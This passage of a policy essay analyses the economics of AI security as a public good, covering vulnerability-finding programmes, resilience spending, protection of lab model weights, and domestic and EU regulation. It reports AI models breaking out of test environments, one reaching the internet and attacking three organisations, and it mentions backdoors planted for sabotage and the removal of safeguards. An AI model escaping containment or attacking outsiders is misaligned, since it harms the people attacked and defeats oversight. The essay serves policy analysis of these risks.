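Software repairs can benefit the whole world even when few people have access to the tool that finds the flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large technology and security firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, without releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was worried about large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks. The programme, Project Glasswing, let the firms search for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

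Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The developers have since fixed the flaw, and anyone who installs the new version is protected from it.

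Access to the model could be restricted, but the benefit of the wolfSSL repair was close to a global public good. If a government had paid for that repair, its country's share of the benefit would have been roughly its residents' share of the devices at risk. Other repairs have more local benefits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. If a water company repairs a program it wrote for itself, the benefit goes to its own customers. But many of the new partners maintain code that organisations around the world rely on, so their repairs benefit far more people abroad. How much each country gains also depends on how quickly its users install the updates.

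The argument that secrecy wastes value is weaker here, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that it kept access restricted because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In October it moved the partners into a wider programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security teams.

Finding flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The company pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it may have missed some fixes made without an announcement. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic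 for withholding details.

Later figures did little to weaken the criticism. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the programme had produced 37,966 findings by November. Anthropic's public register listed 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Poireault's report drew on an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 15 new fixes since September.

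The figure of 217 understates what the programme achieved. It can't include the partners' repairs to their own products, because Mozilla alone made 271. But there is a shortage of people to check and repair open-source code. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It now offers maintainers free scans, but they have to sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

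Such a programme can create work abroad as well as benefits. A company in one country runs the search, and maintainers in others, many of them volunteers, check what it finds. A government that wanted more repairs might get more of them by paying maintainers than by spending the same money on further searches. But most of the people who benefited would live abroad, so a self-interested state would pay for less of this work than the world needs.

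### Normal AI accidents and national advantage

Jackson's case for resilience rests on an idea from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technology. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave operators little time to respond. For example, two minor failures might together start a fire and silence the alarm. AI agents act quickly, often inside systems that already have these traits, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even if everyone tries to prevent them.

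Jackson argues that in such a world, a country should judge its AI strategy by net benefit, meaning its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Being first to develop advanced AI then matters less than it seems, because both the gains and the harm build up over years of use.

He illustrates this with four hypothetical futures. All assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, but they differ in how much damage comes with it. He then compares the first country to develop the technology with a runner-up that starts later but suffers 5 percent less damage. The amounts in the table, in billions of dollars a year, are invented for illustration. In this example, AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and no damage spreads between the two.

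| Scenario | Incidents | Leader's damage | Leader's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | Mostly small and local | 20 | 80 | 81 |
| 2. Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent | 98 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 3. Small net cost | Frequent, large and spreading | 102 | −2 | 3.1 |
| 4. Large net cost | Close to catastrophic | 200 | −100 | −90 |

If the runner-up starts three years late, its total net benefit in the second scenario overtakes the leader's a little over four years after the leader began. In the first scenario, this would take 243 years. In the third and fourth, the runner-up is never behind, because the leader loses money from the start. In the fourth, however, both countries would have been better off without the technology.

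Jackson doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and his comparison leaves out the price of the resilience measures. With these numbers, cutting the damage by 5 percent is worth $1 billion a year in the first scenario and $10 billion in the fourth, so a programme that costs $3 billion a year would pay for itself in every scenario except the first. A self-interested state also has no reason to care about overtaking a rival as such, so it would value the same saving equally whether it was ahead or behind.

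Spending on resilience at home is worthwhile even without an AI race, however. Many resilience measures work whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI system caused the damage, so a government can use them before it knows the cause. Some would be useful even if the AI threat never appeared, since better preparation for an engineered pandemic also helps against a natural one. Countries that never tried to develop advanced AI need protection too, because accidents in other countries may affect them. Jackson finds that the AI strategies of the United States, China and the European Union all include measures against AI risk, but don't treat the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

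### Disasters a country can survive

Even the worst of Jackson's four scenarios stops short of human extinction. He left out the extremes on purpose and warns against reading this as a reason to ignore them. The choice matters a great deal for the value of resilience. The same 5 percent reduction is worth more as the damage grows across the four scenarios, but backup generators and vaccine stockpiles would have no value if a catastrophe left no survivors.

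How much a state should value resilience therefore depends on which risks dominate. Let *S* be the yearly loss that its residents can expect from disasters their country would survive, and *U* the expected yearly loss from a catastrophe that no country would survive. In both cases, the expected loss is the chance of the event multiplied by the harm it would do at home. A resilience programme removes a fraction *r* of *S* but does nothing about *U*. A prevention programme at the same price removes a fraction *q* of *U*. Ignoring any smaller disasters that prevention also stops, the state does better with resilience if

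*r*·*S* > *q*·*U*

Suppose resilience would remove 10 percent of *S*, and prevention would remove 1 percent of *U*. If *S* is $20 billion a year, resilience saves $2 billion, and prevention saves more only if *U* is above $200 billion. Any estimate of *U* is largely a guess, so two governments with the same values and budget could reasonably choose differently.

Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe is 5 billion deaths. A disaster at that threshold would still leave billions of people alive, and where people survived could depend on food reserves or working power stations. Resilience might be worth more to a state in such a disaster than in any smaller one.

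Some resilience measures could also stop a disaster from becoming unsurvivable. Early detection might contain an engineered disease while it was still local, and isolating networks might limit how far a dangerous AI system spreads. Jackson adds that moderate disasters may be steps towards extreme ones, which would give governments a chance to take useful measures. But a country that has prepared only for accidents may be badly prepared for a hostile AI system, which could attack its backups as well.

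### Adaptation and prevention

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that governments have concentrated too much on controlling which AI systems companies build and how those systems spread. Such control becomes harder as more developers learn to build advanced systems, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They want societies to adapt as well, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

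Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses. For a cyberattack on a hospital, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, secure software might block the attack, and offline records might let doctors resume work if it succeeded. They apply the same framework to election manipulation and to loss of control to AI decision-makers, so they don't limit adaptation to minor harms.

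Models with public weights strengthen their argument because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also points out that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put the best of these models only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. They made societal resilience a separate priority in 2026 because rising numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

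None of these researchers wants to give up on prevention. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controlling AI systems, much as sea walls complement cuts in emissions. Özcan and colleagues would allow powerful models to be released only if there is credible evidence that developers and governments can manage the risks. Jackson also says that he is not arguing against prevention when he argues for resilience.

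Adaptation can't replace prevention, even for disasters that countries would survive, because defenders may be at a disadvantage. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues cite a study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defenders also need time. Anthropic gave them a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview, but they still struggled to repair flaws as fast as the model found them. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A country that spends only on resilience relies on others for that time, often on a foreign company that must keep attackers from getting its most dangerous models.

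## Securing AI laboratories against theft

A restricted model gives defenders a head start, but they lose it if someone steals the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates the research investment behind leading model weights at billions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the same model for only the cost of the theft, and can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards.

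### Who gains when a theft fails

If a foreign government tries to steal a model and fails, the laboratory's home country keeps its technological lead. American officials worry most about China. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring US technology. Keeping the lead benefits the home country but disadvantages the country that attempted the theft. Because a copied model still works for its owner, both countries could have used it if the theft had succeeded, in hospitals and factories as well as in weapons.

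Preventing theft also keeps the model from criminals and terrorists, who might steal it themselves or get it from a government that stole it. According to the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the theft of highly capable models could speed up cyberattacks or lead to new pandemics. Preventing these harms benefits every country.

Many defences against theft also make sabotage harder. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign power that plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw it can exploit later, and saves it for a war. Preventing this protects the laboratory's customers wherever they live.

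The table adds up these effects for one prevented theft. The amounts, in billions of dollars, are invented.

| Effect | Home country | Thief's country | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lead | 10 | −8 | 0 | 2 |
| Limiting spread | 5 | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| Preventing sabotage | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | −7 | 16 | 26 |

The home share is about 65 percent. Without the benefit of limiting spread, it would be 200 percent, because the home country would gain $12 billion and the world as a whole only $6 billion. Under the stopping rule above, a self-interested state would then keep spending until another dollar brought the world 50 cents. A state that cares mainly about its lead can therefore spend more on security than is best for the world. If the main risk is instead that dangerous tools will leak from its laboratories to criminals, a state would spend too little.

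### Five levels of security

Laboratories' security against theft is usually measured on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated which attackers could use each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company that helped write the report. The report then defined five security levels, each for a stronger class of attacker. Gekker and colleagues have since estimated how long it would take to reach the top three.

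| Level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About 1 year, with private money |
| SL4 | Highly sophisticated attackers | 2–3 years, with private money |
| SL5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | At least 5 years, with government help |

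Irregular sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and three of its employees, including the lead author, worked on the 2026 agenda. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias. The estimates are still expert judgement from people who may profit if governments act on them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* is a little more optimistic and places the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would still leave them exposed to the strongest attackers.

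Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that the defences work, since a spy agency that had copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A laboratory can lose valuable secrets without losing its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The report lists 44 attack methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Leaks could reduce technological leads and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire.

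Someone who steals a training method still needs chips, data and money to build a model with it. Foreign companies and governments have these, but most criminals don't. Protecting methods therefore probably does more to preserve a country's lead than to limit spread, which gives it a higher home share than protecting weights.

### The price of the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires SL5 to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. Under the draft, laboratories would keep their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, hold model weights in even more isolated areas, and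 limit access to closely vetted staff.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In their July 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues put the earliest possible date five years away, in 2031. Much of the work can't be rushed, because secure buildings take years to build and chip makers settle their designs years ahead. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

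Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions in funding", but does not break the figure down. The government would own them and run them with companies, after small pilots that could run trained models but not train large new ones. Part of the money would buy computing power that the country could use anyway, so the security alone would cost less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for such facilities, limited, like the pilots, to running trained models.

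The US government has started to help. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave officials 90 days to plan the government's access to computing power, including high-security facilities. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies would share intelligence about threats with these companies and help them vet staff, test defences and make data centres more secure. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility, "not a private business decision".

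### The least protected laboratory

A criminal group that wants a dangerous model doesn't care which laboratory it comes from. Limiting the spread of such models is therefore close to what Barrett calls a weakest-link good, because one poorly protected laboratory with a comparable model can undo much of the others' work.

Suppose five laboratories have equally capable models, and a serious attempt to steal any one of them succeeds 20 percent of the time. Four of the laboratories improve their defences until the chance is 2 percent. A thief who knows this will go to the fifth, where the chance is still 20 percent, so the four have not made the world safer. If thieves can't tell which laboratory is weakest, the improvements do help. Before them, a thief who tried all five once, with independent chances of success, would get at least one model 67 percent of the time. After four laboratories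 improve, this falls to 26 percent, and if the fifth follows, to about 10 percent.

When all five laboratories are in one country, its government can pay for security at the weakest or make rules for all of them. Neither option works as well when the weakest is abroad. But a government can also publish what it knows about defence, and the United States already does some of this. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* from NIST, the US standards agency, is public guidance that a data centre in any country could follow. In July the agency also held a workshop with talks on SL3 and SL5 (NIST, 2026).

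Such guidance has a low home share, though it costs little compared with a secure data centre. A self-interested state has less reason to give foreign laboratories more than guidance, because stronger defences at a rival's laboratory would keep out the state's own spies as well as criminals. Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some of its tamper-proofing technology even from American industry, and recommends that the government license or release what it can.

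### Open weights and short leads

Thieves have no reason to steal a model if they can download an equally good one. A licence gives a developer little control over weights it has published. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade military use. They also note that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so a laboratory can be the weakest link without ever being broken into.

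The gap between the best open models and the most advanced ones therefore limits how long security can keep a capability scarce. An Epoch AI report from 2024, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The more recent Singapore Consensus put it at 3 to 12 months. If a country's lead were worth $1 billion a month, preventing the theft of a new model would save the country $3 billion to $12 billion. A $30 billion programme with no other benefits would have to prevent three to ten such thefts to pay for itself.

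Besides using open models, a developer can catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. This can copy much of the better model's ability without access to its weights. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a bill that would have NIST advise companies on countering this. One of the bill's sponsors argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. If that is right, protecting a lead could also benefit other countries, which would otherwise miss out on models that companies decided not to develop because of it.

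Even without copying, capabilities get cheaper to reproduce. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who acquire a capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. As chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the number of such actors grows and can eventually exceed what the authorities can police. Sytsma concludes that controls which raise the cost provide only a limited delay, which governments should use to build other defences, especially around the materials and equipment needed to turn a capability into harm. By the same reasoning, the months gained by preventing theft are worth more to countries that use them to prepare for outbreaks or repair software, as the partners in Project Glasswing were trying to do.

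A short lead might be worth a great deal if the leader could make it permanent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts this view of AI that can match people at most tasks with another, in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead disappears. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, whose models could help build better ones. A government that expected a permanent lead would pay far more for security than the monthly figure above suggests, and its rivals would have more reason to attempt theft or sabotage.

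Protection against sabotage remains valuable whichever view is right, because customers need to know that nobody has tampered with the model they use, even if a similar one is free to download.

### Why companies don't pay for everything

AI companies already have a strong reason to guard their most valuable property, so public money might only replace theirs. Nevo argues that the companies bear only a fraction of the harm when security fails. A backdoor saved for wartime does the company no harm in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' own plans from 2025. Google DeepMind's plan called for only SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's made no concrete security commitments for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.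 RAND researchers also found that security rules for nuclear, chemical and healthcare companies arose from a belief that market forces weren't enough, which gives Nevo's argument some support.

Companies follow the same stopping rule as states. If a company receives 20 percent of the national benefit of its security, it stops spending when another dollar would bring the country $5, of which the company would receive $1. If the government paid 80 cents of every dollar, the company would choose the level of security that is best for the country, much as cost-sharing did in theory for NATO's depots. Gekker and colleagues also recommend sharing costs, through direct funding, tax incentives or purchases tied to a security level.

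A subsidy may add little security if it covers defences that a company would have bought anyway, because the company can spend the savings on something else (crowding out). If Gekker and colleagues are right that companies can reach SL4 with private money, public money adds most beyond that level, where companies need intelligence about foreign spies, stricter vetting and secure sites. A government could also require companies to protect their model weights at their own expense, as an Illinois law will from January 2027.

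For a country with a long lead in AI, laboratory security can keep an even larger share of its benefits at home than hardening the power grid does. The country also has little reason to cut its own security spending when other countries spend more, because their security doesn't protect its lead. But keeping most of the benefits at home doesn't guarantee a good return. A hardened grid helps whether an attacker stole a model, downloaded it or built it, while an expensive secure data centre may protect a lead that lasts only months.

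Most countries have no leading laboratory to protect. They benefit when foreign companies keep dangerous models away from criminals, but the same security prevents these countries from copying the models for their own use.

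## Regulating a country's own AI developers

A country with leading laboratories can also require them to build safer models. The regulator's staff and offices may be the smallest part of the cost. Companies have to pay for tests, paperwork and safeguards, and they lose income if a model reaches the market late. Most of these costs don't appear in a public budget, but residents still bear them.

### Who pays and who gains

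Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all of the benefit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) illustrates this burden. To detect misuse of Fable 5, one of its most advanced models, the company had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it said had "real costs". Many users also complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic had chosen these measures itself, but a law requiring them would impose similar burdens.

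A developer's home country is in much the same position as the developer. Suppose that country requires several months of testing before a model's release, and a fifth of the model's users live there. The amounts in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Effect | Developer's country | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's budget | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Tests, paperwork and safeguards | −200 | −50 | −250 |
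| Developer's lost profit | −250 | −50 | −300 |
| Users' wait for the model | −40 | −160 | −200 |
| Safer model | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | −140 | 1,340 | 1,200 |

Foreign customers bear some of the costs through higher prices and longer waits, and foreign shareholders bear some through lost profits. The rule brings the world $2.50 for every dollar it costs. A self-interested state would still reject it, because its residents bear about 68 percent of the costs and get only 20 percent of the benefit.

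The stopping rule changes slightly for regulation, because the state no longer bears the whole cost. If a fraction *k* of the last dollar of cost and a fraction *h* of the benefit fall at home, the state stops tightening the regulation when that dollar brings the world *k*/*h* dollars of benefit. With the shares in the table, that is about $3.38.

A government that regulates a foreign company can make the opposite mistake and regulate too strictly. Suppose another fifth of the users live in the European Union, which imposes the same rule on the same developer. The EU pays the $50 million for the regulator, and its residents bear $10 million in higher prices and $40 million in waiting. That is only an eighth of the total cost, so a self-interested EU would keep tightening the rule until another dollar of cost brought the world only about 63 cents in benefits. The company might leave the European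 market, which is one check on this.

Most of American developers' users live abroad. According to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, almost 90 percent of the chatbot's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada. Airefs, a software vendor, put the American share of ChatGPT's visitors higher, at 18 percent in October 2026. If everyone's safety counted equally, Americans would therefore receive between 10 and 20 percent of the benefit from preventing harms that reach people through their own use of the chatbot, such as bad medical advice.

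Income is much more concentrated in the United States than users are. The Decoder reports that Pinterest earns an average of $7.64 from each American user and 21 cents from each user elsewhere. If ChatGPT's advertising followed that pattern and a tenth of its users were American, those users would bring in about 80 percent of the advertising income. The amount advertisers pay to reach people is a poor measure of what safety is worth to those people. But measuring the benefit by willingness to pay would raise the American share, as it would for catastrophes.

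Other harms can reach people who have never used the model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two such incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In such cases, the home share depends on where the potential victims are, not on where the developer's customers are. For a global catastrophe, the American share would be about 4 percent, as calculated earlier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives cross-border harms as one reason to prefer international agreements to domestic regulation.

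### Rules on developers and rules on products

A government can regulate the companies that develop models on its territory, or the AI products that people buy and use there. The two kinds of rule protect different people:

| Who benefits | Rule on domestic developers | Rule on products sold at home |
|---|---|---|
| Residents using a domestic model | Yes | Yes |
| Residents using a foreign model | No | Yes |
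| Foreigners using a domestic model | Yes | Only if the developer sells the same version abroad |
| Foreigners using a foreign model | No | Only if the developer sells the same version abroad |

Product rules suit countries that import their AI, because local inspectors can reach the sellers and business users even if they can't reach the laboratory. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots in the EU now have to tell people they are talking to a machine, and that AI-generated images need labels. These rules protect a resident of Lyon whether the model comes from Paris, California or Hangzhou, and most of the benefit stays where the rules apply.

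Enforcing such rules requires many local authorities. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their contact point to the European Commission. The EU has also postponed its rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

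Product rules can make products less safe if they apply only to the companies that adapt a model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version of the analysis, the developer brings the model to safety level *β*₀ at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀². The specialist then raises the level to *β*₁ at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)², and the two share revenue of *r*·*β*₁.

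For example, let both cost constants be 1, let *r* be 4, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches level 2 and each company earns 3. If the law requires the specialist to reach at least 1.6, the developer can stop its own safety work, because the specialist has to reach that level anyway. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, the specialist's falls to 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

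Rules work better when they cover both companies. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 1.2 and the finished product 2.4, the product is a fifth safer than without regulation, and each company earns 3.36. Without the rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little, much like NATO's members. In the full model, the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue, and weak rules are still harmful across a wide range of settings. The result is theoretical, and it should matter less for a small country, since a developer that sells worldwide has little reason to change its model for one small market.

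### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The EU also regulates the models themselves. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most advanced models must reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the law identifies these models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

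Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. The office can demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and order a company to fix a model or withdraw it from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

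The EU AI Office is small for the task of supervising general-purpose AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people, while Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for this supervision. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice".

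The summer's break-ins may lead to the first formal investigations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether their models had hit any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission could open investigations in December or January. Officially, it is still assessing the companies' replies.

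The law exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Legal experts and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) have questioned whether the law covers those risks. If it doesn't, the EU can make a foreign model safer for European customers but has little control over tests that could harm Europeans before the model goes on sale.

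### American controls

The United States has most of the leading developers within its borders, so it can act before they release a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says developers could then volunteer unreleased models for review. Through the order, the government also asked companies for 30 days of early access, according to the French advisory body Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

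Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

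On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme is now voluntary in name only. The group criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

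A ban that applies only to foreigners mostly burdens people whom a self-interested state ignores, so such a state would use it too readily. The June order also burdened Americans, because Anthropic couldn't comply without cutting off its American customers. The benefits are harder to assess. Keeping a dangerous hacking tool from criminals would protect people everywhere, but if Anthropic was right about the flaws, the order prevented little harm. The classified test could help other governments too, but only if the United States shares it.

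TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* says British and European companies that had started using Fable 5 probably had to return to earlier models. According to Fortune (2026), European businesses worried most that a foreign government could cut them off "with no warning and no appeal".

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to all foreigners. American regulators have also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these export rules don't cover, and a Fable user never receives the model's weights or code. If the courts reject the order's reasoning, the government will need other powers to restrict models in this way.

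### When activity moves abroad

Regulation achieves less if the risky work moves to another country, or if customers switch to a foreign model. Suppose a rule cuts the expected harm from a domestic model from $10 to $6 per user, while a foreign alternative causes $14 of harm per user. If more than half of users switch, total harm rises. If the foreign model is as harmful as the domestic one was before the rule, switching reduces the benefit of the rule but can't raise total harm above its original level.

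Computing can move abroad quickly when a government bans it. After China prohibited bitcoin mining in 2021, its recorded share of the world's mining fell from over 40 percent to almost zero within months, though some miners in China continued in secret. The American share roughly doubled. A leading AI laboratory would be harder to move because it depends on specialist staff as well as machines. A testing requirement would also give it less reason to leave than a ban would.

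Customers can switch suppliers more easily than laboratories can move. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the June shutdown has already intensified efforts elsewhere to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems under a country's own control. If those efforts succeed, American regulation will protect fewer people abroad.

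American companies also use foreign models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models with open weights. Low prices and easy customisation attracted such companies, so their choice isn't evidence that regulation drove them away from American models. But they do have alternatives to American models, and stricter rules for American developers would not make those alternatives safer. Product rules can cover the businesses that use them, and the chairs recommended one such rule, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

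A rival developer may also have its own reasons for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is not a stable outcome, and the companies can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

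For example, suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race, but by only 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Both would then be better off slowing down only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 percent. This threshold would be lower if the companies also counted the harm to other people, as governments presumably would. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before the other responds. A country that slows its own developers therefore has an interest in making their progress visible to rivals and in seeing the rivals' progress.

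### When strict rules spread

A company may apply one country's rule everywhere if making separate versions would cost more than complying everywhere. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple initially allowed them only in the EU, since software is easier to vary by country.

AI rules could benefit mainly the country that makes them, or everyone. A developer can add a warning label for European users alone, but training a second version of a leading model is expensive, so changes made in training are more likely to reach users elsewhere. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while Meta has not. Signing shows that American companies will accept European rules to some extent,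 but not that they have changed the models they sell elsewhere. The June shutdown is more direct evidence that a rule's effects can spread, since an order about foreigners ended up applying to everyone. Anthropic might have kept its American customers if it had had a reliable way to check nationality.

If an EU rule spreads, people abroad gain and the EU's share of the total benefit falls, but Europeans are no less protected, so a self-interested EU would have no reason to relax the rule. Blomquist and colleagues expect that a great power may set standards mainly for its own benefit and still help other countries. But they warn that uncoordinated decisions by several powers could intensify an AI race.

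Other countries can also use the results of regulation without adopting the rules. Christoph notes that if the AI Office obtains useful information about models, regulators elsewhere can build on it. An international network that includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States is already developing shared evaluation methods. The quality of the tests limits what the members can share. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

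## Alignment research as a global public good

Regulators can require only safety methods that already exist. Alignment research is the search for new ones, and any government with capable researchers can fund it, even if the country has no leading AI developer.

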